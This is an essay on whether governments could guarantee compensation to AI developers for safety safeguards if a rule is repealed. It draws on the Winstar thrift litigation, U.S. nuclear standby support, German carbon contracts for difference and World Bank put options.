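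The accounting also inflated reported profits. A failed thrift's old loans were worth less than their face value, and the buyer could usually record the difference as a gain over about seven years. If that gain equaled the $734 million in goodwill, Glendale could add about $105 million a year to its profits while subtracting only $18 million a year for goodwill.

In 1989 Congress concluded that this kind of accounting had hidden the crisis and made it worse. It passed a law that, after a short transition, stopped thrifts from counting goodwill towards their core capital. Regulators seized the thrifts belonging to the other two companies in the case, Winstar and Statesman, for having too little capital. Glendale survived by raising money from private investors, and all three companies sued the government.

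### Why the promise counted as a contract

The government argued that the merger documents only described the rules in force at the time. The Court disagreed, partly because each merger agreement incorporated the regulators' resolutions and letters, which set out how the thrift could treat goodwill. The Court also thought it would have been irrational for Glendale to stake its existence on rules that regulators often changed, unless it had a binding promise. An AI developer that could easily survive a repeal would find this second argument harder to use.

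The government had accepted the risk that the law would change, so it owed damages when it did. The regulators had not promised that Congress would leave the law alone, since they had no power over that. Justice David Souter compared their promise to a contract that it will rain tomorrow, in which someone who can't control the weather agrees to pay if it doesn't rain.

This reasoning avoids the rule that one legislature normally can't bind the next. The government argued that sovereign power is given up in a contract only if the terms are unmistakable. The Court replied that damages would leave Congress free to apply its new capital rules to every thrift, including Glendale. The Court would have answered differently if the contract had promised a tax exemption, because damages would have refunded the tax.

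Seven of the nine justices found the government liable, though they didn't agree on all the reasons. Whether a similar guarantee would be enforceable still depends a lot on its wording and on the agency's powers. Congress had specifically authorised the thrift regulators to guarantee buyers against loss, and an agency without that authority might not be able to make such a promise. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* describes a later case in which an appeals court found that the contract put the risk of new regulation on the investors.

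An ordinary safety law usually contains no promise to companies, so if California repealed SB 53, a developer that had spent heavily to comply would have little chance of recovering its money under *Winstar*.

### What the thrifts received, and when

The ruling found the government liable but did not decide how much it owed. Murphy (2001), in *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*, counted 120 similar cases with claims of $20–30 billion. Five years after the ruling, only 15 had ended. In 1997, a trial judge rejected the government's main defences, called its arguments weak and suggested settlement talks, but the government kept contesting individual cases.

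Courts can measure this loss in several ways. In the opening example, the firm spent 100 on a safeguard that would have been worth 160 if the rule had survived. Expectation damages would give the firm the 160 it expected, while reliance damages would repay the 100 it spent because of the promise. Restitution would return any benefit the government had received from the firm, which is often very hard to value.

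Glendale's case shows how much the choice of damages measure can matter. A trial court awarded Glendale $909 million, but an appeals court cancelled the award in 2001 because it considered both restitution and lost profits too speculative. Glendale then won $381 million in reliance damages. According to the Department of Justice, the appeals court upheld that sum on 9 August 2004, 15 years after the 1989 law took effect.

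A delay that long can destroy a guarantee's value. If paid promptly, reliance damages of 100 would be more than enough to make the firm in the example invest early. If the firm had to wait 15 years and discounted future money at 8% a year, the 100 would be worth only about 32, less than half of the 70 it needs. Interest could make up for the wait, but courts usually can't award interest against the federal government for the years before a judgment unless a contract or statute provides for it.

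Some thrifts also lost money by continuing to operate after the government broke its contracts with them. Crowell & Moring's *You Makes Your Choice And Takes Your Chances* (2006) reports that an appeals court took away a $118 million restitution award from the bank Old Stone because it had chosen to keep operating after the breach. The bank kept $74.5 million for the costs of coping with the breach. A similar rule would be perverse for AI safety, since it could penalise a developer for keeping its safeguards running. A guarantee would need a term ensuring that keeping them running doesn't reduce the payment.

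In December 2015, the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, paid $513.6 million to end the last active case. By then, the fund it used had received $2.3 billion from the Treasury for goodwill cases, about 8% of the $30 billion the thrifts had originally sought. The comparison is rough because the fund may have paid some awards from other money, but it suggests that companies greatly exaggerate their losses, that courts undercompensate them, or both.

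### Insurance against slow regulators

In 2005 Congress tried a guarantee with amounts fixed in advance. Utilities hadn't ordered a new American nuclear plant for nearly 30 years, and investors worried that regulators or lawsuits could keep a finished reactor idle. The Department of Energy's *Standby Support for Certain Nuclear Plant Delays* (2006) set up contracts to compensate developers for such delays. The U.S. Code's *Standby support for certain nuclear plant delays* allowed the department to cover six reactors of at most three designs.

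| | First two reactors | Next four reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of covered costs | 100% | 50% |
| When cover begins | First day of the delay | After six months |
| Most that one reactor can receive | $500 million | $250 million |

The covered costs were loan payments and the extra cost of buying electricity that the idle reactor should have supplied. Suppose these came to $50 million a month and a covered delay lasted a year. One of the first two reactors would receive the maximum of $500 million toward its $600 million in costs. One of the next four would receive half its costs for the last six months, or $150 million.

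According to the Department of Energy's *Standby Support Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2006), the covered events were the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's failure to finish certain reviews on schedule, hearings held before a reactor could operate, and some lawsuits. The law excluded normal business risks, events within the developer's control, and delays caused by the developer's failure to do something the law required. These exclusions kept developers from charging the public for their own mistakes.

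The guarantee was less generous than it appeared from its limits, because the Department of Energy could pay only if Congress or the developers had supplied enough money. If Congress supplied none, the developers would be funding their own insurance.

No developer appears to have signed a final contract for standby support. In May 2006 Pete Domenici, chairman of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2006), called effective insurance essential for the 19 or so reactors that companies were planning. Only two of the reactors planned then have started up, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. They were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Construction problems and the bankruptcy of their designer, Westinghouse, caused much of the delay, and standby support wasn't meant to cover either.

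Congress had insured the developers against a real risk, but they turned out to face a larger one. An AI guarantee could fail in the same way. A developer that drops a safeguard because customers complain that it slows the product would probably have dropped it whether or not the law survived.

### A guaranteed carbon price

A steelmaker considering a cleaner furnace has much the same problem as an AI developer considering a safeguard. The furnace pays for itself only if emitting carbon stays expensive. In the European Union, large industrial emitters must hand over an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the price of an allowance depends heavily on how many the authorities issue. If the authorities later issue more, the price could fall so far that the steelmaker loses money on the furnace.

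A carbon contract for difference protects the steelmaker by fixing a "strike price" for each tonne it avoids emitting. If the market price is lower, the government pays the difference, and if the market price is higher, the company does. With a strike price of €100, a market price of P and a cut of Q tonnes, the government pays

(100 − P) × Q.

A put option gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to sell at the strike price. The company normally pays for this right in advance. The table compares the two for a company that cuts emissions by one million tonnes.

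| Market price per tonne | Value of the cut without a guarantee | Payment under the contract | Total with the contract | Total with a put option, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | €60 million | Company receives €40 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| €100 | €100 million | None | €100 million | €100 million |
| €120 | €120 million | Company repays €20 million | €100 million | €120 million |

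In 2009, Roland Ismer and Karsten Neuhoff proposed that governments sell put options on emission allowances to make their climate policy more believable. If a government weakened its policy and the allowance price fell below the strike price, option holders would sell it allowances for more than they were worth. The risk of this loss would give the government a reason to keep its policy strict.

The more contracts a government has signed, the stronger its reason to keep the price up. If the contracts cover 50 million tonnes a year, letting the price fall from €100 to €60 a tonne costs the government €2 billion a year. If they cover one million tonnes, it costs €40 million. Only the larger sum is likely to worry a finance minister, although each company has the same protection in both cases.

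A government guarantee against policy reversal partly addresses the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, because a later government that reverses the policy has to pay for some of the earlier investors' losses out of its budget.

The type of guarantee also affects whether companies have a reason to defend the policy. With a contract for difference, the company in the table ends up with €100 million at any carbon price, so it has no financial reason to do so. This is a drawback because companies that have already invested can help defend a strict rule, as carmakers did in California. With a put option, the company keeps some financial reason to defend the policy because it still gains when the carbon price rises above €100.

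### The German and World Bank auctions

Germany held its first auction of these contracts in 2024. Companies in industries such as chemicals, glass and paper bid the amount of support they would need per tonne of emissions avoided, and the lowest bids had the best chance. In October 2024 the government awarded 15-year contracts worth up to €2.8 billion to 15 companies, which expected to avoid up to 17 million tonnes of emissions. Payments depend on how much a company cuts its emissions. They also vary with energy prices, so the contracts insure companies against changes in those prices as well as changes in policy.

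The scheme has survived a change of government. The coalition that took office in May 2025 renamed the contracts and in October began preparing a second round worth up to €6 billion.

However, the contracts probably do little to deter Germany from weakening its carbon policy. They cost at most about €190 million a year on average, a tiny part of a federal budget of roughly €500 billion. Germany also can't set the European carbon price alone, so it might have to pay because other countries had voted for a weaker policy.

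The World Bank used put options to rescue projects after a market had collapsed. Companies in poorer countries had installed equipment to capture methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, because they could sell carbon credits under a United Nations scheme. When demand fell, the credits became almost worthless, and owners had little reason to keep the equipment running. At its first auction, in July 2015, the bank sold 12 companies the right to sell it credits for 8.7 million tonnes of emissions cuts at $2.40 a tonne. The bank paid only when a company delivered credits for verified cuts.

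The auction addressed the decision to keep operating equipment, because some of it already existed. The bank issued the options as bonds, so companies relied on its excellent credit rating and on money that donor governments had already committed, rather than on a future legislature.

### Does having to pay change a government's mind?

American court cases suggest that the threat of damages may not deter a government from breaking its promises. By 1992 a trial court had ruled that the government had broken its promise to Winstar. In 1993 Congress nevertheless repealed a tax benefit that regulators had promised to other buyers of failed thrifts. A court later found that this was also a breach, and the government settled all eight resulting cases. The threat of damages may have seemed weak in 1993, because an appeals court had temporarily sided with the government over goodwill.

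Nuclear waste is a clearer example. The federal government promised to start collecting spent fuel from power plants by January 1998 and didn't. By 2010 utilities had brought 72 claims for more than $50 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2011 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2010). The country still has no permanent place to put the fuel. Years of lawsuits haven't overcome the political opposition to choosing a site.

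Part of the explanation may be where the money comes from. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* describes a standing federal fund that pays court awards when no other money is legally available, without a new vote in Congress. Between 2008 and 2025, the fund paid about $60 billion for claims of all kinds. Automatic payment helps the company that is owed money, but it puts little pressure on the officials who broke the promise, because the money doesn't come out of a budget they control and they don't have to defend the expense in public.

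### What an AI guarantee would need

A guarantee for AI safeguards could use parts of all three schemes. The design here is extrapolated from them rather than taken from a published proposal.

A government guarantee would need to specify a safeguard that an outsider can measure. A share of computing power is a poor choice, as the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge showed. Better candidates are a named security standard that an auditor can test, a minimum number of days of outside testing before each release, or the share of a developer's AI agents that its monitoring systems cover. Measuring that share would have been useful before the attack on Hugging Face, when some of OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running.

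The contract would also have to define what counts as a reversal. Repeal is easy to recognise, but a government can also postpone a rule, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk systems, replace it with a weaker one, as Colorado did with its AI law, or stop enforcing it. A good trigger might be that, on a fixed date, no law in force requires the developer to have the safeguard. This would cover repeal, delay and replacement with a law that drops the requirement. The guarantee wouldn't pay out if Congress displaced a state law with an equally strict federal one, since the developer would have lost nothing. The trigger wouldn't cover a law that stays in force but isn't enforced, and covering that case would probably require an arbitrator to decide whether enforcement had stopped.

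Payment would also have to depend on upkeep. In the opening example, the original spending is 70 and upkeep is 80 a year, so covering both for three years would cost 310. The payer could pay the 70 after the repeal and the remaining 240 in yearly instalments, each conditional on an inspection confirming the upkeep.

Offering the same terms to every large developer would be cheaper. With no sales lost to rivals, the yearly payment falls to 50 and the three-year total to 220. To get this saving, the payer would need to sign up nearly all serious competitors, because one fast rival without safeguards could still take sales from those that signed.

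Deciding who should pay is probably the hardest part of designing a guarantee. California could guarantee the duties in SB 53, but if Congress overrode that law, California would have to pay for a decision it had opposed. The developer would be protected, but the members of Congress responsible would bear none of the cost. If the federal government guaranteed a federal rule, the government that changed the rule would at least have to pay for the change.

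### Setting a price without a market

Carbon contracts work smoothly because allowances have a public price. AI safety has no such price, but Congress designed standby support to work without one, by paying documented costs up to a limit. However, a developer knows its own costs much better than the government does and has an incentive to overstate them. It could, for example, claim the salaries of engineers who work mostly on products. The thrifts claimed $30 billion, which shows how large claims can become when the parties haven't agreed on the sums beforehand.

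An auction can reveal costs if enough companies compete, as in Germany, where the government could reject expensive bids in favour of cheaper ones. But an AI auction might have only five or six serious bidders, and the government would want all of them to take part, so none would have much reason to bid low. A fixed payment for each safeguard, based on an independent estimate of its cost, looks more practical. Paying only part of the cost, as standby support did for the later reactors, would also give developers a reason to keep their costs down.

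### Paying firms for what they should do anyway

Many people will object to giving public money to some of the world's richest companies for not endangering the public. The usual principle is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. A guarantee also pays companies that would have kept their safeguards without it. If five developers each receive 120 for keeping a safeguard for a year after repeal, and three would have kept it anyway, the government has spent 600 to save two safeguards, or 300 each.

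Defenders of guarantees could reply that the public pays only if its representatives remove a rule they had asked companies to prepare for. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the thrifts' case, holding that a government can't push the cost of new laws onto contractors after accepting that risk itself. This argument is persuasive for a developer that invested early at the government's request, but much weaker for one that is only obeying a law already in force, because companies normally bear the risk that laws will change.

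A guarantee should therefore cover early or unusually expensive safeguards and leave the basic ones to ordinary law. It should also pay little enough that the developer is still worse off after a repeal than if the rule had survived. The payment of 70 in the opening example does this, whereas a much larger one could lead the firm to lobby for repeal.

### When the old safeguard is the wrong one

The promise in *Winstar* let thrifts count supervisory goodwill as capital, which made weak thrifts look strong even though goodwill couldn't repay depositors. Congress had good reasons to end this practice, and the Court acknowledged that such agreements can deter necessary regulation by making it more expensive.

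AI safeguards may become outdated much faster than accounting rules. A test designed for chatbots may miss the dangers of agents that work together for days. If a legislature had to pay developers whenever it replaced such a test, it might keep a useless one to save money. Carbon contracts mostly avoid this problem because they reward lower emissions and let a company change how it achieves them, but AI safety has no equally simple measure of results.

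A three-year guarantee would cover the period when a new rule is most vulnerable to reversal, without tying developers to old technology for a decade. The contract could also let a developer switch to a different safeguard if an independent evaluator found it at least as good, and cancel the payment if a stricter legal requirement replaced the old one. Both terms would give the evaluator a lot of power, and developers would press it to approve cheaper substitutes.

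### Legislatures that won't fund the promise

The FDIC warned that the fund responsible for the goodwill cases would go broke if it had to pay every judgment, a total that could exceed $20 billion, according to American Banker's *Treasury to Tap FSLIC Fund To Cover Goodwill Damages*. Congress later agreed to provide whatever sums the cases required, but it could have refused. Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* notes that Congress can forbid the use of federal money for certain settlements and judgments, and did so after the Civil War.

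Courts can also interrupt the funding. In November 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court removed €60 billion from the climate fund that was meant to pay for the carbon contracts, just before the first auction was due. The government had to rework its budget before it could hold the auction in 2024.

An AI guarantee would face an extra political difficulty. A new government that repealed a safeguard as wasteful would then have to pay developers to keep it. The government would have an obvious reason to stop the instalments, and voters might well agree.

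The safest solution is for the government to put the money in an outside trust when it signs the contract. If the law survives until the guarantee expires, the trustee returns the money. This protects developers from a later legislature and also discourages that legislature from repealing the law, since it would lose the refund. However, the original government has to find all the money at once, for a repeal that may never happen.

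Even then, the amount at stake might be too small to influence the decision. If the 120 in the example means $120 million, guarantees for five developers would cost $600 million, less than 0.01% of a year's federal spending. The trade group CCIA expects a budget gain about a thousand times as large from overriding state AI laws. A legislator who expected even 1% of that gain would accept the $600 million loss. At this scale, a guarantee could persuade developers to invest before they know whether a rule will last, but it would do very little to keep the rule in place.
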